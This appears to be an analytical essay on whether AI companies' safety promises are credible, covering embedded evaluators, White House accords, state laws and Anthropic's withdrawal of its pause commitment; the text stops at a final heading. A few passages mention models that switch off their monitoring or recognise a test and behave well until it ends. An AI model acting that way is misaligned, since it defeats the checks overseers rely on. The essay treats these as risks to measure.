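*Rules Rather than Discretion*, a 1977 paper by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, describes promises that are worth making but later worth breaking, a problem economists call "time inconsistency". In one of its examples, a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences there. If people believe the announcement, they build elsewhere. But once thousands of families have built there anyway, the government's best option is to protect them. People expect this, so they don't believe the announcement. The government would break its promise even though its aims hadn't changed and nothing had surprised it, because the promise was useful only while it could influence where people built.

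An AI company can face the same problem. Suppose it promises in 2026 to stop training if its model fails a certain test, and the promise wins it staff, customers and goodwill. In 2028 the model fails. The company already has these benefits, the model has cost billions, and a rival is three months behind. Its leaders may sincerely conclude that carrying on is now best for everyone, using the same replacement argument that they used to justify building in the first place. A consequentialist leader is especially likely to reason this way. Such a leader can still make a believable promise, but only by arranging in advance for breaking it to have worse consequences than keeping it.

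Listeners also learn little about a company from a promise it can break without penalty. Suppose half of all AI companies are careful and half are careless. If they all promise to stop, a listener should still put the chance that any one of them is careful at 50%. Now suppose breaking the promise carries a heavy penalty, so all the careful companies make it but only a third of the careless ones do. Then 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 75% of the companies that promise are careful.

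### When a self-interested company keeps its word

A company that cares only about its own interests will keep a promise if

chance of detection × loss when caught > gain from breaking it.

Suppose a company gains $100 million by ignoring a failed test and loses $150 million if it is caught. If the chance of detection is 0.5, the expected loss is 0.5 × 150 = $75 million, which is less than the gain, so the company breaks its promise. If the chance is 0.9, the expected loss is $135 million and the company keeps its promise. The expected loss exceeds the gain when the chance of detection is above 100 / 150, or about 0.67.

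If the gain rises to 160, even certain detection won't deter the company, because it would still gain 10 after paying the 150 penalty. The gain from ignoring a failed test will probably rise as AI becomes more valuable, but a penalty fixed in 2026 will stay the same unless someone increases it.

Vague wording also weakens a promise because critics who can't tell exactly what the company promised may punish it even when it behaves well. Suppose a company that keeps its word still has a 0.3 chance of suffering the loss of 150. Breaking the promise raises that chance to 0.9, so the extra expected loss is only 0.6 × 150 = 90. The company is then better off cheating, even though the chance of detection is still 0.9.

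The condition leaves out conscience, which clearly influenced people in the experiments. It also assumes that someone will be around to impose the loss. Nobody can impose a penalty after a catastrophe that kills everyone, so the promise has to concern something people can observe earlier, such as a test result or a launch.

### The parts of a commitment

The hypothetical company in the last section promised to stop training "if outside testers show that our model can escape its controls and we can't fix the problem within 90 days, even if our rivals carry on". This promise is clearer than most corporate pledges, but it is missing several parts.

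| Part | What it settles | In the invented promise |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What event brings the promise into force | An escape from controls, with no named test or pass mark |
| Action | What the company will then do | Stop training, though it could go on selling the model |
| Scope | Which models and activities it covers | "Our model", which could mean one model or all of them |
| Duration | When it starts and ends | Not stated |
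| Verifier | Who decides whether the company has complied | Outside testers, whom the company may choose itself |
| Consequence | What the company loses by breaking it | Not stated |
| Exit clause | When the company may suspend or change it | None, though it rules out competition as an excuse |

A promise can sound stronger without an exit clause. But if the company later needs one, it will write it under pressure, when outsiders have the least reason to trust its judgement.

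Listeners also need to know what kind of statement they are hearing, and a single document can contain several. In his September essay, Amodei set out a three-step plan. The first step was to admit outside evaluators, and he wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing to this step now". This is a promise that doesn't depend on what anyone else does. He also called on governments to require the same of other companies, which is a recommendation, and Anthropic loses nothing if governments ignore it. The second and third steps were common standards for companies in democratic countries and coordination with authoritarian governments. No company can deliver either of these alone, and Anthropic didn't promise them.

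Amodei described the evaluators as part of "a broader push to redouble efforts" on safety. Redoubling efforts is a goal, which a company can miss without breaking a promise. He later said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible. That is a conditional commitment, which applies only if a stated event occurs or if others do the same. A legal duty, unlike a goal or a commitment, binds a company even if it doesn't agree.

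Conditional commitments can protect a careful company from being overtaken, but they can also fail to take effect. Suppose five companies each promise to slow down if the other four do. If one refuses, all five can continue at full speed without breaking a promise. A lower threshold, such as any three of the five, prevents a single company from blocking the rest. The condition should also specify who counts the companies and when the slowdown begins, or each may wait for the others to go first.

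### Embedded evaluators

The first step of Amodei's plan, embedding evaluators, has become the main test of whether outsiders can check an AI company's promises. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access to the company. Amodei wanted them to verify that Anthropic follows its safety practices and commitments, to report incidents, and to examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

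A few days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control and to accept no payment that depends on their findings. They want companies to admit several organisations with different expertise, give them the same access as senior staff who do comparable work, and protect them from retaliation, including the loss of funding after an unflattering report. They would let companies remove some information before publication, but only temporarily and for reasons such as security, privacy and critical intellectual property.

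On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. It had also engaged SecureBio and Accenture. Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over their conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

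That power soon limited what the evaluator METR could publish. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released on 5 November, examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable concern if the aim is to slow the race, but the redactions mean that readers have to take METR's word for much of the argument. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, found that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from some stated exceptions.

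METR had at least negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and to say whether METR's findings depended on that information. Otherwise, readers might have assumed they were seeing the best evidence.

A second document published that day shows why a commitment needs an outside verifier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed an early-warning threshold already. Companies tie promises to thresholds like this one. When the evidence is ambiguous, a company that judges its own models has an obvious reason to decide that they haven't crossed the threshold.

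Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. He also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds gaps in AEF-1, the independence standard that the Forum's letter gives as an example. Its employment check misses people who recently worked for the company or have a job offer from it, and the standard can't address an evaluator's fear of losing access next time.

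Embedded evaluators help meet the credibility condition mostly by raising the chance of detection. They can't fine the company or stop a training run, so the company's loss from being caught depends on what customers, investors, staff and governments do after reading the report. Anthropic could end the arrangement, as Gyges says, but not quietly, and people would draw conclusions from the timing. METR is therefore useful as a witness, but it has much less power than a bank regulator.

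OpenAI has made a similar commitment, but its scope depends heavily on the word "some". Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They will get "some of the same internal resources" as OpenAI's researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months. It can't publish anything it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. METR's first assessment will cover a single training run, OpenAI's largest of its kind so far.

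Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators and thinks the work is valuable, but he says it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord, and didn't mention the pledge. If Altman had said in September how many people would have access, to which systems and for how long, there would be no dispute about whether OpenAI had met the pledge.

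### The White House commitments of 2023 and 2026

The best evidence on whether AI companies keep voluntary commitments comes from an earlier set of eight, which 16 companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024. These included testing models before release, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it) and reporting what models can and can't do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's public documents, up to the end of 2024, for evidence that it had met each indicator.

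The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple scored lowest, with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on this, so the other five averaged a little over 50%.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so these figures don't mean that companies broke 47% of their promises. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company might guard its weights closely but have good security reasons not to say how. Some companies scored zero on weight security partly because they mostly don't develop models. The audit also can't show whether the companies that scored well did anything they wouldn't have done without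 the commitments.

Still, two years after the first companies signed, someone who had carefully read hundreds of documents couldn't tell whether the companies had done what they said. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments. For example, the companies committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", but nobody can say when a team is empowered. The researchers recommend that each commitment specify its goal and what would count as evidence of meeting it, apply only to companies for which it makes sense, and let the public check whether it was met, perhaps through a progress report after six months.

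The next White House agreement has some of the same faults. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, agreeing to internal controls, monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) calls the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, 2026). Basu sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

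In December the White House added deadlines, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. This improves on 2023 because on 1 January a journalist can ask each company to name its auditor, and a company that cannot name one has missed the deadline. But the only certain penalty for failing to meet these commitments is embarrassment. The auditors are also due a month before the standards, and without standards they can only report whether a company follows its own rules.

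### Limits on capability

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a more ambitious commitment. Companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The plan does not yet bind any company. If companies adopted it, reaching a limit would trigger the requirement to demonstrate safeguards, and the commitment's effect would depend on how companies measured AI against that limit.

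OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Roughly, a model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20, and one that gives it 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that a company can calculate easily and compare over time.

Four days later Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but he objected to the measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by getting rewards for completing tasks. This training can make a model much better at breaking into computers, for example,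 without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models grew more dangerous.

Any commitment with a numerical trigger runs this risk. A company that has promised not to exceed a number will look for progress that the number doesn't measure, even if nobody there intends to cheat. One remedy is to use several measures and let an outside body replace any that stop working, though this loses some of the appealing simplicity of a single number.

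The other half of the proposal, "adequate safeguards", is even harder to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of verifying and auditing puts "the cart before the horse". Companies don't make structured claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Until there is, a promise to run a named test and publish the result is more useful than a promise that a model is safe.

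### What state laws add

Some of these promises are becoming legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers of advanced AI with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and is the first state law to require annual independent audits, beginning in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

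The penalties are small by the standard of the credibility condition. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company the law covers. If delaying a launch would cost $100 million, the fine alone won't persuade a company to delay. The laws help more with detection, because they require incident reports and make it safer for employees to speak up. They also bind rivals, so a company can't excuse itself by pointing to a competitor that made no promise.

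California's law also allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer fails to follow its own published framework, which lets a court enforce a voluntary promise. But the fines also give lawyers a reason to remove precise commitments from the framework, since a promise to take "appropriate measures" is hard to violate. A law that enforces companies' own promises therefore needs to set minimum requirements for what those promises contain.

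### Rewriting a vague pledge

Suppose an invented AI company has published this pledge:

> Safety is our highest priority. We will never release a model unless we are confident that it is safe, and we are committed to working with independent experts.

Nobody outside the company can observe its confidence, and it could satisfy the last clause by inviting a professor to lunch. With all seven parts, the pledge might read:

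> From 1 March 2027 to 28 February 2030, we will test every model trained with more computing power than any we have today. Two outside laboratories, named below, will give each model 100 chances to switch off the monitoring we use to control it. If it succeeds even once, we will not release it or use it in our own work until it passes a new test. The laboratories will publish each result within 30 days, and we cannot edit or delay it. We have placed $150 million with a trustee, who will give the money to a medical charity if both laboratories report that we broke this promise. We may change these terms only by publishing the new text and our reasons 180 days in advance, and never while a model is failing the test.

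The second version is longer and much less comfortable for the company, which might have to shelve an expensive model. Even so, an unsafe model could pass the test. A model that could switch off its monitoring on 3% of attempts would pass about one time in twenty, because 0.97^100 ≈ 0.05. A model might also recognise the test and behave well until it was over. The company should publish these limits alongside the promise, since people who discover them later will feel misled.

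The deposit may also be too small. It is large enough if the company would gain $100 million by breaking the promise and the laboratories would detect a breach nine times in ten. If an early release would be worth $1 billion, at the same detection rate, the company would need to deposit more than $1.1 billion for the money alone to deter a breach, and few boards would agree to that. The damage to the company's reputation makes up some of the difference, and a law could make up more.

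### What advocates and researchers can promise

An advocate can make promises about her own conduct, but not about when AI development will pause, because she can't stop anybody's training run. She can promise to publish the names of her funders, correct mistakes as prominently as she made them, and criticise a practice in a company she admires as readily as in one she dislikes. She can also say what would change her mind. An advocate for outside safety tests might promise to stop asking for them if, after three years, they had found nothing that the companies' own tests had missed. Opponents could hold her to that promise, which gives them a reason to take her seriously now.

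A researcher at an AI company has to be careful with the word "we", because "we will stop if the test fails" is a prediction about her managers unless she has authority over training. She can promise not to work on a particular project, or to go to the board if someone asks her to change a safety result. She could also say that she has asked the company to publish a test and will report in June whether it has done so. She might lose her job for keeping a promise like that, so people have some reason to believe she means it.

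Outside evaluators can close some of the gaps that Bak-Coleman found by making promises of their own. One might write:

> I will publish the result of this test by 30 June, whatever it shows. I own no shares in the company, and I will not work for it or accept money from it for two years after the test.

Anyone can check on 1 July whether she has published the result, and a new job at the company would be hard to hide. Her shareholdings are private, so she should declare them to the publisher of her report and agree to let the publisher check them.

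## Changing or withdrawing a commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) contained the best-known promise by an AI company to stop, and Anthropic withdrew that promise after almost two and a half years. The case is worth studying because every version of the policy is public, as is much of the argument over what it meant.

### The promise and its exit clause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 19 September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to adopt a stricter set of safeguards. Anthropic called each set an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more.

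In bold on the second page of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to comply with the safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this wording in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund of the AI governance organisation GovAI, traces the history of the policy's exit clause, which was narrow at first. In the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In version 2, of October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, but it would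 then have to work hard to persuade the US government to regulate. Ordinary competition could therefore trigger the later clause, even if no bad actor was involved.

Anthropic also kept a general right to revise the policy, and nothing in particular had to happen before it used that right.

Anthropic also made smaller adjustments. In October 2024 it reported several occasions when it had not followed the letter of its own rules, including a round of tests finished three days late. The new policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the relevant danger came from large numbers of users bypassing a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. Both changes are defensible,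 but each relaxed a requirement at about the time it became inconvenient.

### What version 3.0 removed and what replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* dropped the promise to pause on 24 February 2026. The company now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, but moved a tougher security standard, meant to stop governments from stealing its models, from the commitments to the recommendations.

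Anthropic added a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The Roadmap sets out goals, described as "not hard commitments", and the company publicly grades its progress towards them. The Risk Reports, due every three to six months, give the company's assessment of the danger from its models and its reasons for going ahead. If those reasons rest heavily on the risk that other developers would create anyway, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

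The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that could dramatically speed up AI research) in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
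- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

If a rival is three months behind Anthropic and has weak safeguards, neither condition holds, so Anthropic doesn't have to wait. This is the situation the replacement argument describes, and probably the one in which outsiders would most like somebody to wait. Anthropic also doesn't have to wait if it can't tell how good its rivals' safeguards are, because both conditions require evidence. Under version 2, the promise still applied when Anthropic was uncertain about a rival. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it might lower, and now starts with weaker ones that it might raise.

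Anthropic has revised the policy four times since then. Version 3.1, in April, made explicit that the company remains free to pause in other circumstances, but this is only a permission, so an outsider can't predict anything from it. Version 3.2 strengthened outside scrutiny by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

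Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, shows how a company can change a promise by changing what triggers it. Anthropic will treat AI research as automated if, among other things, AI seems to have doubled the overall rate of progress. If AI tools would have doubled that rate but a chip shortage halved it again, progress would look normal, and under version 3.4 the model would not have crossed the threshold. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect a runaway acceleration, which would not be happening in this case. The explanation is reasonable, but people are far less likely to notice when a company changes a definition than when it deletes a promise.

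The same version reduced the number of employees who must see the full Risk Reports from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200. It also required the company to disclose each redaction it makes for the public. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on what had changed in the policy, so readers don't have to compare versions. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current.

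The weaker commitments have had some effect. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal of becoming better at finding weaknesses in its safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It reported meeting that goal in October 2026, almost three months early. No threat of a pause was needed, although Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself.

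Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that in November Anthropic put off training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei called the decision proactive and said no safety incident had prompted it. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. He proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and notes that Anthropic adopted the wait only "as an experiment".

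The delay is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes slow down without having promised to, but it doesn't show what would make the company slow down again.

### What staff told people the promise meant

Many of the people who felt betrayed in February had relied on more than the RSP's text. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP "binds them to a mast". (In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can't steer towards the Sirens' song.) He says some also told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from hackers working for governments.

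These conversations were mostly private, and Habryka is one witness, but one public exchange supports him. A critic complained that the RSP didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher whose extinction estimate caused a stir in 2026, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the document. After version 3.0 came out, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy stated its lines clearly, not that Anthropic would never move them.

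Hubinger's comment, read literally, allows Anthropic to change the policy. But the critic wanted to know what Anthropic would do, and the accurate answer was that it planned to pause under the stated conditions unless it changed the policy first. Hubinger may well have expected the conditions to stay in place. Williams and Freund blame the company for giving the impression that the promise was binding and for not correcting it.

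In version 3.0, Anthropic also made the old promise sound firm, writing that the previous policy had committed it to keeping risks acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This description overlooks the exit clause. Since the company itself summarised the policy this way, it is understandable that outsiders read it as unconditional.

Mowshowitz thinks this was the second such episode. People had earlier understood from Anthropic's staff that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and some decided whether to support it on that basis. He grants that Anthropic may never strictly have promised this, but objects that it knew what people believed and let them go on believing it.

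### The case for withdrawing and the case against

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It wrote that if one careful company pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. It had hoped that its thresholds would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to achieve some of the higher safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the security needed to stop the most capable governments was "currently not possible".

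It had also proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, adds that the old promise gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. Doing so could force the company into a ruinous pause. He says he felt this pressure himself, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls because of it. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, while admitting that this was becoming harder to rule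 out and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. (It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway.)

Karnofsky is right about the incentive, but removing the pause is only one way to deal with it. If a company has too much at stake to judge its own models fairly, outsiders could judge them instead. They would face the same unclear evidence, but they wouldn't lose billions by concluding that a model had crossed the threshold. Under version 3.0, Anthropic still decides whether a model is "highly capable", and deciding that it is can still lead to delays and an external review.

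Mowshowitz and Habryka accept much of Anthropic's case. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable, says that abandoning it was right, and thinks Anthropic should never have published it. Mowshowitz thanks the company for announcing the change instead of quietly breaking its word later. But they object to the idea that a good reason for abandoning a promise cancels the obligation it created. People relied on the promise, and Anthropic gained from that. Habryka thinks its employees gained too, because the promise made working there more acceptable to people worried about AI.

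The commentator 1a3orn noticed that critics of the change tended to talk about broken promises and duties, while its defenders talked about the greater good. Habryka replied, "I think both are right!" A company can be right to abandon a bad promise and still owe something for having made it. He added that holding people to account also has good consequences, which most people sense without needing the argument. For example, it makes later promises more credible.

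Williams and Freund first viewed the change negatively, then became more positive. They see three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and pause, falling behind less careful rivals; keep the promise but use the exit clause when the time comes, which would tempt it to understate the extra risk it was adding; or drop the promise openly and offer something else. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow.

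But Williams and Freund also list losses from the change. Breaking the old promise would have brought Anthropic scrutiny, and perhaps action from regulators, whereas admitting to unacceptable danger in a Risk Report and then justifying going ahead will not have the same effect. Eleven other companies have published similar frameworks, and some may treat Anthropic's change as permission to weaken theirs. Williams and Freund also think Anthropic could have replaced the promise with less demanding ones that it was sure to keep, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

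Their argument shows that an open withdrawal is better than a secret breach, but not that the conditions for withdrawal had been met. The exit clause applied when a rival was about to pass a threshold without proper safeguards, and Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It therefore used its general right to revise, not the exception it had announced. A narrow exit clause gives listeners little protection if the company can rewrite the whole document instead.

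### How people react to leaders who change course

No experiment has tested an AI company that withdraws a safety promise. The nearest ones concern politicians, business leaders and ordinary hypocrites.

*Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?* (Kreps, Laurin and Merritt, 2017) reports 15 studies with 5,552 participants. Participants read about a leader who defended a position on moral grounds or on practical ones, such as benefits to the economy, and later changed sides. They judged the leader more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support if the original position had been a moral one. The effect was larger among people who disliked the new position, but it persisted among those who fully agreed with it.

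The researchers tried various ways of softening the reaction, with little success. They found some evidence that leaders looked more courageous if they described a personally transformative experience or blamed outside circumstances, but no less hypocritical. Anthropic's explanation relies heavily on outside circumstances, namely its rivals and the political climate. On this evidence, the explanation may win the company some respect without making it look less hypocritical.

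Political scientists have studied how the public reacts when a leader backs down from a threat. In Tomz's *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Americans read about a country that invaded its neighbour. Some read that the president had said the United States would stay out, and it did. Others read that the president had threatened to drive the invaders back and then did nothing. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher in the second group. The difference was larger if the president had escalated further before backing down. Tomz found preliminary evidence that people were worried about the reputation of the country and its leaders.

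A good reason can reduce the penalty for withdrawing a commitment. *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (Levendusky and Horowitz, 2012) found that a president who attributed a reversal to new information lost significantly less approval than one who did not.

Only some of Anthropic's reasons were new. It could not have known in 2023 how ambiguous its biological tests would be. But competition was predictable, and Anthropic had written an exception for reckless rivals into the first version of its commitments. Critics had warned for years that competitive pressure would erode them, so this reason sounded to them like an old objection that Anthropic had finally accepted.

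Another difference is that the president in Tomz's experiment backed down after the invasion, whereas Anthropic withdrew its commitment before it had declared that any model required a pause. Withdrawing early may well lose the company less trust, since nobody has yet seen it break the commitment when it applied, but the experiment can't confirm this.

Research on hypocrisy helps explain why critics cared so much about what Anthropic had gained. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) proposes that people dislike hypocrites for sending a false signal. When a man condemns people who waste energy, listeners infer that he doesn't waste it himself. In the paper's five studies, condemning a behaviour was a more convincing sign of virtue than claiming to avoid it. Participants judged hypocrites more harshly than people who lied outright about their own conduct. But they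 didn't think badly of "honest" hypocrites, who condemned a behaviour and admitted doing it too. Admitting to an unrelated fault did not improve participants' opinion of a hypocrite.

If this applies to companies, Anthropic's promise to pause worked as a signal about its character, and the withdrawal made people question whether they should have believed it. It also suggests that an admission has to be about the behaviour in question. In his November essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic has surely "made many mistakes" in handling the tension between leading the field and speeding it up. He would probably gain more by saying that the company had let people believe it would pause regardless of what its rivals did.

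### Choosing how strongly to word a promise

Moral, rule-like language can win trust, but it also makes a later change look like hypocrisy. People generally prefer partners who follow rules, and the chief executive with the free meals won more support with a moral justification. People will probably trust a company more if it says "We will never release a model that fails this test" than if it says "our current plan is not to release a model that fails this test", but the company will probably also lose more trust if it changes its mind.

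Suppose strong wording brings a gain in trust of G over cautious wording, and costs an extra C if the speaker later reverses. If q is the chance of a reversal, strong wording is worth using only when

G > q × C, which is the same as q < G / C.

If the gain G is 10 points and the extra loss C is 30, the speaker should use strong wording only if the chance of a reversal is below one in three. These numbers are invented, and no experiment has measured both G and C for the same promise about AI.

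The chance of a reversal also grows with time. If a company has a 15% chance each year of needing to drop the promise, the chance is 1 − 0.85² = 28% over two years and 1 − 0.85³ = 39% over three. With the numbers above, "never" would suit a two-year promise but not a three-year one. The company can make a firm rule with an end date instead of choosing between a permanent rule and a vague goal. Anthropic's 2023 promise had no end date, although it covered safeguards that nobody had yet defined.

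The calculation includes only the speaker's losses. An engineer who turned down another job because she believed a company's promise also loses out if the company breaks it, and a company that chooses its wording only to maximise trust is treating her belief as a resource. A speaker who privately thinks there is a 30% chance of a reversal should tell listeners that, even if the strong wording scores higher in the calculation.

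### How to withdraw a promise

A company, researcher or campaigner withdrawing a promise can take six steps to limit the damage. Anthropic took some of them in February 2026.

1. Announce the change before you need it. Anthropic did this, and Mowshowitz gives it credit. But version 3.0 took effect on the day of the announcement, and the policy requires no longer notice than that. Several months would let staff, customers and regulators object while the old promise still applies.

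2. Call it a withdrawal. Anthropic wrote that its approach had changed, but its log of versions describes 3.0 as a "comprehensive rewrite". The log in May offered marked-up comparisons for the three small updates that followed and none for the rewrite itself. The first sentence of the announcement could have been "We no longer promise to pause if our safeguards fall behind."

3. Say who relied on the old promise. For an AI company this could include employees, investors, rivals that copied the policy and campaigners who defended it. Karnofsky says he has seen few concrete examples of people who made plans because of the RSP. The company is in a good position to find out, since it can start by asking its own staff why they joined.

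4. Give the real reason, and say when you learned of it. If the reason is competition, say so. If critics raised it three years ago, admit that they were right.

5. State what still binds you. Anthropic's division between its own plans and its recommendations helps here. But Williams and Freund find it unclear whether the company would pause if it couldn't meet even the new, smaller commitments, and a reader shouldn't have to guess.

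6. Ask an outsider to report on the change. Anthropic commissions a review about once a year of whether it followed its own procedures. That review wouldn't establish whether the reason for a withdrawal was true or how much protection the public had lost. An outside evaluator could publish answers to both questions before the change takes effect.

Employees who vouched for the promise also have a duty to tell their audience when it stops being true. A researcher who has told people at conferences that her company will pause, for example, should not leave them to learn from a changelog that this has changed. Hubinger partly did this when he said that people should now put less weight on the original case for such policies.

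Critics can hold themselves accountable for their predictions in the same way. Mowshowitz promised in April that if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost to itself, he would say publicly that he had been wrong about the company. The November delay shows why he should have been more precise. It is unclear whether six weeks counts as "extended", and a rise in the share price makes the cost hard to see.

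### An example of a withdrawal

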